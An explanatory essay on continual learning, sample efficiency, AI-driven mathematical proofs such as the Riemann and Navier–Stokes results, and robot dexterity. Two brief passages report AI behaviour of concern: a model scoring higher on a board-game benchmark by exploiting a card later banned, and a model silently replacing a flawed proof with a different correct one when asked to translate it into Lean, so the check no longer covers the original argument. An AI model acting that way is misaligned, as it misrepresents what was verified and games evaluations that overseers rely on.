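A model with two weights can show the problem. Suppose it predicts the price of a breakfast by adding one weight for coffee and one for a roll, and both weights start at zero. In task A, it learns that a coffee and a roll together cost $6. Training raises both weights equally, because both contributed to the error, and stops at $3 each. In task B, it learns that a coffee alone costs $2. Training lowers the coffee weight to $2 and leaves the roll weight at $3, since the order included no roll. The model now gets task B right but prices the full breakfast at $5 instead of $6.

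The model could have fit both facts with values of $2 for coffee and $4 for a roll. Training that alternated between the two tasks would have reached those values, but training on B alone did not, because the penalty measured only errors on B. In an LLM, each weight can affect many abilities, so new training can damage seemingly unrelated skills.

Developers can avoid this by mixing old material with the new. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most common way to add a lot of new data has been to discard the old network and train another from scratch on everything, which may cost millions of dollars each time for an LLM. The brain seems to avoid the problem by dividing learning between two regions. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in patterns that overlap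 very little, while the neocortex changes gradually.

*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting in a real but small LLM with 4 billion weights. The researchers invented twenty facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and trained the model on them one after another. When they repeated the same statement of each fact, the model afterwards answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly. When they used 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. The original model answered 91% correctly when given the relevant fact in its prompt, although those answers were marked more leniently.

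Forgetting may be easier to fix than these scores suggest. How well the model remembered a fact depended on how the researchers trained the later facts, and hardly at all on how they had trained the fact itself. Even when the model failed every question about a fact, it typically kept about 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to a plain statement of that fact. But a model that forgets half of twenty sentences is still far from being able to learn a job, and nobody has published the same test on a leading model.

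### Networks that stop learning

Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new, a separate problem called loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated it by training a network on thousands of small tasks made from ImageNet photographs, such as telling cats from houses. The network got worse at learning the tasks even though they did not get harder. An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. In related experiments, many of the network's units had almost stopped responding to any input, and training could barely change them.

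The remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network in the usual way but also replaces a few units as it goes:

1. The program keeps a running score of how useful each unit is, based on how strongly it responds and how large its outgoing weights are.
2. At each step, it selects a tiny proportion of the least useful units and gives them new random incoming weights.
3. It sets their outgoing weights to zero, so a new unit has no effect on the network's answers until training finds a use for it.
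4. It protects new units from replacement for a while, because they would otherwise score as useless and go straight out again.

At a replacement rate of one in 100,000 per step, a layer of 500 units would replace one about every 200 steps. This small change was enough to keep the network learning with no sign of decline.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who co-wrote the study, has founded a company called Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. Their argument starts from what they call the big world hypothesis, which Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) describes as the claim that, for many problems, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. An agent therefore can't store the best response to every situation and must approximate. An approximation that works well in one place or year will work badly in another,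 so the agent has to keep revising it. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they regard synthetic training data as "a big mistake", and Sutton thinks LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Sutton wants "fundamentally new ideas" instead of more adjustments to deep learning. In his proposed design, which he presented in NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, every component learns all the time and each weight has its own learning speed. This could let weights that hold settled knowledge change slowly while others change fast.

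The big world hypothesis is plausible. No training run could teach a model how every company files its invoices, and companies change their systems anyway. The hypothesis implies that an agent must keep taking in new information, but not that this information has to go into the weights, since an agent could also revise its approximations by keeping good notes.

Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The published experiments don't establish that. Dohare and colleagues distinguish loss of plasticity from forgetting, and in one of their main experiments they kept training on the old images so that forgetting would not interfere. They used much smaller networks than LLMs because a systematic study of LLMs would have cost too much. Even for plasticity, the method has limits. *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining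 plasticity in neural networks* (2025) found that it did not always produce stable learning, and that resetting individual weights worked in more settings than resetting whole units. In *Forager* (2026), Tang, Xiong and colleagues found that such remedies helped agents in a simulated world, but giving the agents a better summary of what they had already seen helped more.

### Working around fixed weights

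Companies already use several substitutes for continual learning:

- **Long context:** the model rereads the record of its past work, which can now run to about a million tokens.
- **Written notes:** the model keeps files for itself and consults them later.
- **Retrieval:** software searches a store of documents or past work and adds the relevant pieces to the prompt.
- **Compaction:** a summary replaces the older parts of a record that has grown too long.
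- **Periodic retraining:** the developer includes new information in the next model.

Of these methods, only retraining changes the model itself, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on the ten-domain test. The others can still make a large difference to results, as the gap between Astra's two harnesses showed.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these substitutes work. In one of its six tasks, a model answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure labels. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The model scores higher if it uses fewer exploratory queries, so it helps to remember what it has discovered. Halfway through, the database changes and some of that knowledge becomes wrong.

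A strong model might score well on such a task without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues also ran each system on every question with no memory of the others. They then calculated what share of the possible improvement came from experience:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%. The best system tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, gained 25.4%. Most of the purpose-built memory systems did worse. One of them, ACE, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4, compared with 20.1% for the same model with its plain history, and cost more than three times as much to run. The systems often failed to correct early mistakes even after feedback exposed them.

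The low figure doesn't mean that these systems learn a quarter as well as people. Asawa and colleagues report no human scores, and perhaps nobody could reach the maximum on tasks such as poker or forecasting outbreaks. The models they tested are also several releases old.

A board game provides a better comparison over time. Epoch AI has models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game in which a player explores a wilderness, and take notes as they play. Its *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported almost no improvement over as many as 30 games. The models scored far below an expert, who reached 20 of 21 objectives. They tried few of the possible decks of cards and kept making the same tactical errors. A guide with an experienced player's advice raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped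 more.

By October, models had begun to improve with practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives in one setting when it had ten games instead of two, and that other leading models gained two or three. GPT-6 Astra had improved its scores even more by exploiting one card that avoids much of the game's difficulty. The best human player also found this trick, and Epoch AI has since banned the card. In July, an outside auditor had complained that models' notes contained contradictions and were filled with irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI says that more capable models now take better notes.

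This improvement came from models with fixed weights, apparently through better general training. It counts against the view that learning from experience needs a different kind of network. But ten games amount to perhaps 30 hours of human play, less than a week's work.

### Changing the weights during use

Other researchers are trying to make models learn on the job by updating their weights, and interest in this is growing quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counts 87 papers on updating models during deployment, including some that give a model a periodic "sleep" phase to move recent experience from its context into its weights.

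Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared the two approaches. They gave a model with 9 billion weights a series of related tasks, such as fixing bugs in one software project. The model attempted each task 16 times, and only the attempts it made before learning from that task counted towards its score. In one version, the model could reread records of its earlier attempts. In another, reinforcement learning adjusted a small set of extra weights after each round. The table gives the average success rate over 109 tasks.

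| What the model carried over | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Changes to its weights | 37.0% |
| Records of past attempts in context | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Context helped much more than changing the weights. The small advantage of combining them could be due to chance in this one comparison, but reinforcement learning raised the average under all four ways of managing context that Mirtaheri and colleagues tried. With records of past attempts, the model stopped looking up things it already knew, but it also started skipping checks it still needed, and on the database tasks it increasingly submitted answers without running any queries. Reinforcement learning restored much of this checking. Context may therefore be better for storing facts, and weights for forming good habits.

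A second comparison, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), was less encouraging. It tested eight methods on an 8-billion-weight model that had to learn to use software tools, then answer questions about finance, then about biology. In one method, the model rewrote its own instructions while its weights stayed fixed. The model improved quickly at finance but lost almost all of that improvement while learning biology, so forgetting can happen even when only the prompt changes. A method called SDFT, which trains a model on new material while keeping it close to its previous behaviour, finished at or above its starting level on all three subjects. But when the researchers used SDFT to update facts that had changed on Wikipedia, it damaged the model's knowledge of facts that had not changed. None of the eight methods did well in every setting.

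Some at Anthropic have been more optimistic. Transformer reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might not be as difficult as it seems, and that researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. As of December 2026, no company has publicly shown a leading model that retains what it learns on the job by updating its weights.

That isn't strong evidence that the science is missing, because companies have other reasons to keep weights fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning is that the model loses its certification. Benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals refer to one exact set of weights, so they no longer apply once the weights change. Chan likewise warns in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* that many methods of evaluating and aligning AI depend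 on the model staying the same. A company might have a working method for continual learning and still prefer to sell a model that keeps notes while its weights stay fixed.

### Words heard and words read

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) says that children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while LLMs typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times the child's 100 million.

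The comparison is a little unfair, because Llama 3 learned much more than any child learns from hearing people talk, including dozens of languages, several programming languages and a large part of what people have written about law, medicine and history.

The BabyLM Challenge makes a fairer comparison by limiting the data. Since 2023, as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) explains, researchers have competed to train the best language model on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a stricter track. The organisers test the models on grammar, for example by checking whether they assign a higher probability to "the keys to the cabinet are here" than to "the keys to the cabinet is here", and on other language tasks. The first contest drew over 30 entries. The best used an improved network design and outperformed some models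 trained on trillions of words. Many teams presented easy text before hard text to imitate childhood, but this mostly didn't help.

These results show that known methods can learn much of a language's grammar from about as many words as a child hears. They don't show that the methods learn as a child does, since the best entries went over the same text many times. BabyLM models are also still far behind children in understanding the world. They can't hold a sensible conversation about everyday life, which most four-year-olds can do after hearing far fewer than 100 million words.

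Evolution partly explains why children can learn from so little experience, but it can't have given them the equivalent of an LLM's pretraining, because the genome is too small to hold it. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, which makes about 750 megabytes for the whole body. The weights of a trillion-weight model take up more than a thousand times as much space. Evolution could have supplied a good layout for the brain, a few useful expectations and an efficient way of learning. But researchers say an efficient way of learning is what AI lacks, so pointing to evolution explains why people are ahead without showing that AI has caught up. Evolution also can't have prepared anyone to drive, yet most people learn in well under 100 hours.

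Another reply is that children also see, hear and touch, so they take in far more data than a count of words suggests. The extra data probably matters for learning about objects, but it matters less for language, since children who are blind from birth learn to talk at close to the usual pace.

The gap in sample efficiency would be closed if a model trained from random weights on only what a twelve-year-old has heard, read and seen could match a twelve-year-old at reading, arithmetic and learning new games. A developer who matched today's leading models with a thousandth of their training data would have made most of that advance.

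### Whether the substitutes are enough

Many people in the industry think that neither gap has to close. Dwarkesh Patel sets out their case in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Models may be a millionth as sample-efficient as people during training, but a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. A user needs the model to learn quickly within a session, and models have been getting better at this. Astra's efficiency at the ARC Prize games supports the argument, since slow learning in training evidently produced a system that learned quickly in use.

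The argument about continual learning is similar. If an employee needs six months to become productive, perhaps a model could hold six months of work in its context. Someone who hears or reads 150 words a minute for six months, or 1,000 working hours, takes in 9 million words, which is about 12 million tokens. That is roughly twelve times what leading models now accept, not counting anything on a screen that isn't text. Engineering has achieved much larger increases than this before.

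Some models also fail to make good use of a long record. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 scored 13 percentage points higher at Earthborne Rangers when software summarised its record at 250,000 tokens than when the record could grow to nearly a million. Claude Fable 5 scored 12 points lower with the shorter record, so at least one model could already benefit from the extra material. Using a long record well looks like a skill that ordinary training can improve.

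The case is weaker where models get little practice. Patel points out that reinforcement learning works best when a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task in identical simulations. They can do that with a programming problem but not with a real online shop, which would block them. Patel thinks this is one reason that models have been slow to improve at using computers. Much valuable work is even harder to repeat. A company negotiates a particular merger once, and a doctor may see a rare disease twice in a career. People get better at such work from a handful of cases, but a model that needs thousands will improve only if its training on other things carries over.

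Notes also convey skill poorly. A radiologist could write down everything they know about reading X-rays, and a trainee who studied the notes would still need to look at many X-rays. An LLM can follow notes about a company's filing system because it already has the skills involved. If a job needs a skill that the LLM's training didn't cover, better notes may not be enough.

The substitutes will therefore probably be good enough for a large share of office work, most of which combines familiar skills with local facts. For that work, continual learning in the weights seems useful but not necessary. The substitutes are much less likely to satisfy Chollet's definition, under which an AI must be able to learn any skill as efficiently as a person. Sample efficiency is more likely to be a missing scientific advance, because researchers have so far worked around the problem with larger models and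 more training data instead of solving it.

An employer could test continual learning by comparing a model that has worked in one job for six months with a fresh copy that has the staff handbook and the other documents a new employee receives. Models would have closed the gap with people if, in many different jobs, the experienced copy beat the fresh one by as much as an experienced employee beats a new one, without getting worse at anything it could do before. Learning stored in notes would count as much as learning stored in weights. If a model could pass using notes alone, Sutton and Javed would be wrong that such learning requires a new kind of network.

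## Checking for missing advances: original discovery and physical skill

Sceptics in 2025 often named two abilities that AI lacked besides learning on the job: making original discoveries, and handling physical objects as well as people do. In 2026 AI systems solved several famous problems in mathematics, some with a lot of human direction. Robots have also improved, but they are still far behind people.

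### The claim that language models cannot originate

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Critics of LLMs have similarly argued that a system that learns by predicting existing text can recombine what people have written but can't come up with anything really new.

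Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, expressed this view in a March 2025 essay. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", but Wolf expected "a country of yes-men on servers". He thought AI laboratories were training excellent students, who answer questions with known answers, rather than great scientists, who ask questions nobody else has thought of or dared to ask.

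Dwarkesh Patel had put a more testable version to Amodei in 2023. He asked why LLMs, which had memorised a large part of human knowledge, had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He argued that a moderately intelligent person who knew that much medicine would surely notice that a treatment for one condition might work for another.

### Three problems solved in 2026

In May an OpenAI model became the first LLM to resolve a fairly famous mathematical problem, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In 1946 Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs of points, out of n points in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four others at that distance. If the spacing is one-fifth, it has twelve, because 3² + 4² = 5² and a point three steps across and four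 steps up is therefore also exactly one unit away. Finer grids do better still, but the improvement is very slow. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than this. For any fixed δ above zero, however small, the number of pairs would eventually stay below

n^(1+δ)

The model disproved the conjecture, so for some fixed δ there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points that exceed the limit. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Most specialists had believed the conjecture, so a model that tended to agree with experts would have been unlikely to refute it.

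Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture in 1939. It is about maps that take in several numbers and return several numbers, using only addition and multiplication. For example, one such map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and another undoes it by turning (u, v) into (u − v², v). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squeezes space near each point, and in this example it is 1 everywhere. Keller conjectured that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a map of the same kind can undo the original.

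Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in July that the conjecture was false. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that he had found a counterexample with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The counterexample settles the question in three or more dimensions but not in two. It is a map that has a constant determinant but sends two different points to the same place, so anyone can check it by calculating the determinant and trying the two points. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, noted that this check is extremely quick and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the example.

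The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many there are below any number x. Below 10 billion, for example, there are 455,052,511 primes, and the formula gives about 3,100 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of x. Bernhard Riemann had connected this error to a function called zeta, which for s greater than 1 is the sum

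1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which can be pictured as points on a plane. He hypothesized that all the points where the function equals zero lie on a single vertical line, except for the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Computers had confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many.

Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026, after about six weeks of work with Claude. He started from a method the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used decades earlier on a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov's method builds a function that is zero many times over at each point on a curve. A function of a given complexity can have only so many zeros, which limits the number of points. With ordinary whole numbers, nothing obvious corresponds to being zero many times over. Alpöge found a setting where he could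 imitate a little of this repetition, and expected that a chain of operations called theta lifts would produce more. Claude suggested how long the chain had to be, which was far longer than a mathematician would normally consider.

Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He also admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*.

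### How anyone can trust a proof that nobody has read

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called a kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so people don't have to understand the argument to know that it is valid. They still need to check that the theorem it proves is the intended one.

Lean's developers and users spent a day doing this and certified the proof in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) after four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved matched the library's statement exactly. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages,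 then accepted the whole argument.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, repeated the process on his university's computers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) also describes a version of only about 76,000 lines, which Anthropic staff and Claude produced within five days and which passed the same kinds of check. Rubinstein has been writing an explanation in ordinary mathematical language with help from several AI models. His draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove.

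### Where the Navier–Stokes proof stands

OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September. The problem is whether a smoothly moving fluid always stays smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI's proof describes a fluid that starts at rest and reaches infinite speed in finite time. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that about 10,000 copies of an AI agent worked on the problem at once and found the proof in 88 hours. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

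The theorem is correct, but the written proof is less certain. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that the two contain different arguments. For example, one bound requires control of four extra derivatives of a function in the paper, but five in the Lean code. The comparison shows that the Lean check doesn't cover the paper's proof, though the researchers do not say that the paper is wrong.

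They illustrate the problem with school algebra. They gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked Astra to translate the proof into Lean, it returned a correct proof instead. Lean accepted it, although the original argument was wrong.

OpenAI's solution also depends on an outside force that pushes the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for solving this problem, allows such a force, but many mathematicians care more about the case without one. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a 79-page paper on the unforced case the same day Alpöge released the Riemann proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, nobody could fully check the paper in late November because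 the two had not yet released a file of numerical data.

The Clay Mathematics Institute said in September that the original problem had "apparently been settled". It will consider awarding a prize only after a solution has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, the institute still saw value in an unhurried review. OpenAI does not intend to claim the money.

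### Whether the systems originated anything

These results refute the claim that LLM-based systems cannot produce important new mathematics. They also answer Patel's 2023 question, at least for mathematics.

The Riemann proof adapts Stepanov's method and uses theta lifts, both of which mathematicians already knew. A critic could say that the systems were therefore still recombining existing ideas, but people make discoveries this way too. If connecting two areas for the first time is only recombination, hardly any human proof is original either. Tao told Patel in March 2026 that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas.

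The people's contribution is harder to judge. OpenAI's model appears to have found the unit distance proof largely by itself. The Riemann proof was joint work, because Alpöge had wanted to solve the problem since he was a student and he chose the approach. In August, Anthropic had asked Claude to try to prove the hypothesis without Alpöge's plan, which came later. Claude failed, although it proved a smaller new result. This suggests that Alpöge's direction mattered, but Claude may also have improved by October.

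Credit for the Navier–Stokes proof is disputed. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on closely related equations, and Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had used drafts the two kept in its programming tool. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the work before the two released it. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI's paper describes the proof as joint work by mathematicians and AI models.

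AI may still be better at finishing a line of research than at starting one. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes ten people like Balaban would have completed it by the 1990s. The second half of the problem is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten knows of no comparable work to build on for this half, and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

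Witten's guess may well be wrong, as similar guesses have been. Only weeks before Alpöge's announcement, Tao speculated that people and AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050. But Witten has identified the right kind of test, because a proof of the second half would be stronger evidence of originality than another completed programme.

### Choosing questions and building theories

People posed all of these problems, most of them decades ago, so solving them does not answer Wolf's complaint that models don't ask new questions. On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists published the statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because mathematicians want understanding and a solution is only a proxy for it.

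Fields medallists are right about this, though they have an interest in saying it, since most of them became famous by solving problems. Almost every number theorist already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and many had published theorems that assumed it. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said that mathematicians really wanted to know why it was true. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago wrote that a proof and an understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

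Some of the most valuable work in mathematics is inventing concepts. Riemann's 1859 paper mattered more for showing that the distribution of the primes depends on the zeros of a function than for any theorem it proved. None of the results of 2026 obviously contributes something of that kind, though it will take time to find out what the Riemann proof contains. If a model came up with a concept or question without prompting, and mathematicians then chose to work on it for years, that would be good evidence against Wolf.

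Lean also gives mathematicians a fast, reliable way to check their work, which other scientists lack. A biologist, for example, may need months to test one idea. If a checker reliably rejects bad ideas, an AI system can try thousands of them without losing much time, and its developers can use the same checker to train it.

In early 2025, José Penadés of Imperial College London tested a research assistant that Google had built from its Gemini models. He and his colleagues had spent years finding out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had discovered, but not yet published, that the DNA gets into new hosts by picking up tails from different viruses. Penadés gave the system the question, and two days later it returned several hypotheses. The one it ranked highest was correct.

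The achievement was real but smaller than it first appeared. Penadés's team had published part of the answer in 2023, and Google's system had access to that paper. The system also could not determine which of its hypotheses was true. Penadés could recognise the right one only because his team had already done the experiments.

Models have become much better since then and can probably propose better hypotheses. They will make the fastest progress in fields where a laboratory can test many candidates quickly, such as molecular design. Progress is likely to be slower where each test is a clinical trial or where scientists disagree about what would count as an answer.

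### Why hands are harder than theorems

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it ...". This observation became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec would therefore have expected a machine to prove theorems before it could tidy a kitchen.

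Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined the parts of the brain that do it. He thought abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People find it hard because they are not very good at it, so a machine has less to match.

This is probably part of the answer, but it doesn't explain the order in which machines acquired skills. Recognising objects and understanding speech are also old abilities, and computers became good at both in the 2010s, well before they were good at research mathematics. They could learn both from the huge numbers of photographs and recordings on the internet, just as LLMs later learned from its text. Nobody had made a comparable record of what people's muscles do and what their skin feels while they button a shirt.

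### Missing touch data

Rodney Brooks made this argument in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Companies such as Tesla and Figure were filming people doing household and factory work, hoping that robots would learn from the videos. Brooks objected that a video shows where a hand goes but not how hard it presses, or when an object begins to slip. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. In an experiment Brooks described, a person took about seven seconds to pick up a match and light it. With numb fingertips, the same person took about four times as long, even though their eyes, muscles and brain were working normally.

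In January 2026 Brooks still predicted that the dexterity of robots in use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He also expected walking humanoids to remain too dangerous to work near people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems.

Brooks is right that video leaves out something important, but robots can do more without touch than his argument implies. In 2023 researchers at Stanford and elsewhere built ALOHA, a cheap pair of robot arms with cameras but no touch sensors. A neural network learned each task by imitating about ten minutes of demonstrations in which a person guided the arms. It could then open a small sauce cup or slot a battery into place 80% to 90% of the time. These were single tasks on a familiar table, so the result is little evidence of how the robot would perform in a new kitchen.

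Robots' bodies may also be part of the difficulty. The 1X employee who loaded a dishwasher so slowly while controlling the NEO robot had human intelligence and a lifetime of experience with dishes. An equally intelligent AI controlling the same robot might not have done much better.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

A useful home robot has to work in homes it has never seen. The company Physical Intelligence tested this in April 2025 with a model called π0.5. It took a model already trained on images and text, then used recordings from about 100 homes to train it to control a wheeled robot with two arms. In new homes, the robot could put dishes in a sink or clothes in a laundry basket, though it often made mistakes. Performance improved as the company added more homes to the training data. With about 100 homes, the model did roughly as well as a version that had also been trained on data from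 the test homes.

This result is promising because it suggests that varied training data can greatly improve a robot's abilities without a new idea. Reliability was a separate problem, and in November 2025 the company addressed it by using reinforcement learning to train a later model on its own attempts. The model succeeded more than 90% of the time at making espresso, assembling boxes and folding simple laundry, but it did less well when the laundry included many kinds of clothing.

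Scores are much lower on long chores. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams competed on 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation, with 200 human demonstrations of each task to learn from. The winning system scored 26%, including credit for tasks it only partly completed. These results are at least about a year old, and robots have probably improved since. But a person could do most of the chores after a single explanation.

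### Learning to drive in 20 hours

When Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, Elon Musk said it showed superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun replied on 22 November 2026 that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", since cars still could not drive themselves at "level 5", which means anywhere and in any conditions a human driver could manage. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while companies like Musk's have billions of hours of data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

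NDTV (2026) quotes three replies from other users, one of whom pointed out that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't explain the gap. Seventeen years contain about 100,000 waking hours, at least 10,000 times fewer than the billions of hours LeCun mentioned. A teenager spends almost none of those waking hours driving.

Another user said that superhuman self-driving cars are already carrying passengers. Waymo's safety record supports this in the cities where it operates, and it's reasonable to question whether level 5 should be the standard. But LeCun's main point was that the cars had needed a great deal of experience, and good performance after vast amounts of training doesn't answer that.

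The third reply compared LeCun to people who had mocked ChatGPT in 2024 because it couldn't count the Rs in "strawberry". Such examples do go out of date quickly. Driving is also a weak example of missing physical skill, because a car has only a few controls and none of them requires nimble fingers. LeCun's example of an eight-year-old is better, because a child of that age can clear a stranger's table, find the bin and wipe up a spill without having seen any of the objects before.

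### Predicting what matters

LeCun thinks machines lack a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of the machine's own actions. A person about to pull a tablecloth can foresee what will happen to the glasses on it. In 2022 he proposed the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, as a way for machines to learn such models.

An LLM can give a probability to every possible next token because there are only perhaps 100,000 of them, but a video has far too many possible next frames for any program to do the same. Even a picture of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30. Some programs produce a single best guess instead, but if a car might turn left or right, the guess with the smallest average error is a blur of both.

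A JEPA doesn't predict the pixels at all. One network, the encoder, turns the part of the video that the program can see, x, into a list of numbers that summarises it. A second network, the predictor, uses this summary to guess the summary of the hidden or future part, y. Training reduces the distance between the guess and the real summary:

| predictor(encoder(x)) − encoder(y) |

The encoder can therefore leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, and keep the position of the car. But training could also make this distance zero by giving every video the same summary, which would make the summaries useless. To prevent this, developers usually calculate the summary of y with a second copy of the encoder that changes slowly.

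In June 2025, while LeCun was still at the company, Meta released V-JEPA 2, which works this way. The researchers trained it on over a million hours of internet video, then trained an extra predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings so that it could predict the effects of the arm's movements. They gave the system a photograph of the goal. It predicted the summary that each of many possible movements would lead to, and chose the movement whose predicted summary was closest to the photograph's. After each move, it observed the scene again and made a new plan.

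The researchers tried the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed none of the training data. It picked up and correctly placed a cup 80% of the time and a box 65% of the time. It took about 16 seconds to plan each movement. The researchers also planned movements with Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes per movement and never completed the pick-and-place task.

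This supports LeCun's view that predicting summaries is more practical than generating whole images, but it doesn't show that a JEPA is the missing advance. V-JEPA 2 moved single objects on a table, and for this task people had to give it photographs of the intermediate stages as well as the goal. Physical Intelligence's robots did more complicated work in more varied places, using models without a JEPA.

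### Whether human-level AI needs a body

The survey definitions of human-level AI require physical skill, and AI systems are far from meeting them. The definitions from Hendrycks and colleagues and from Marcus and Brundage leave out physical skill, and OpenAI's charter is unclear on whether it is required. Taken literally, Chollet's phrase "any skill a human can" includes physical skills such as juggling, but his tests include none.

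There is a good argument for not requiring physical skill in human-level AI. Nobody thinks that a mathematician who becomes paralysed has lost human-level intelligence. An AI without hands can also ask people to do its experiments, as senior scientists often do.

But physical work requires understanding as well as muscles. A surgeon has to judge how hard to pull on tissue, and a cook has to notice that a sauce is about to burn. A paralysed person could still guide a helper through an unfamiliar kitchen, step by step, and would know what to do if a jar would not open. An AI that could not do this, with or without hands, would lack part of human understanding.

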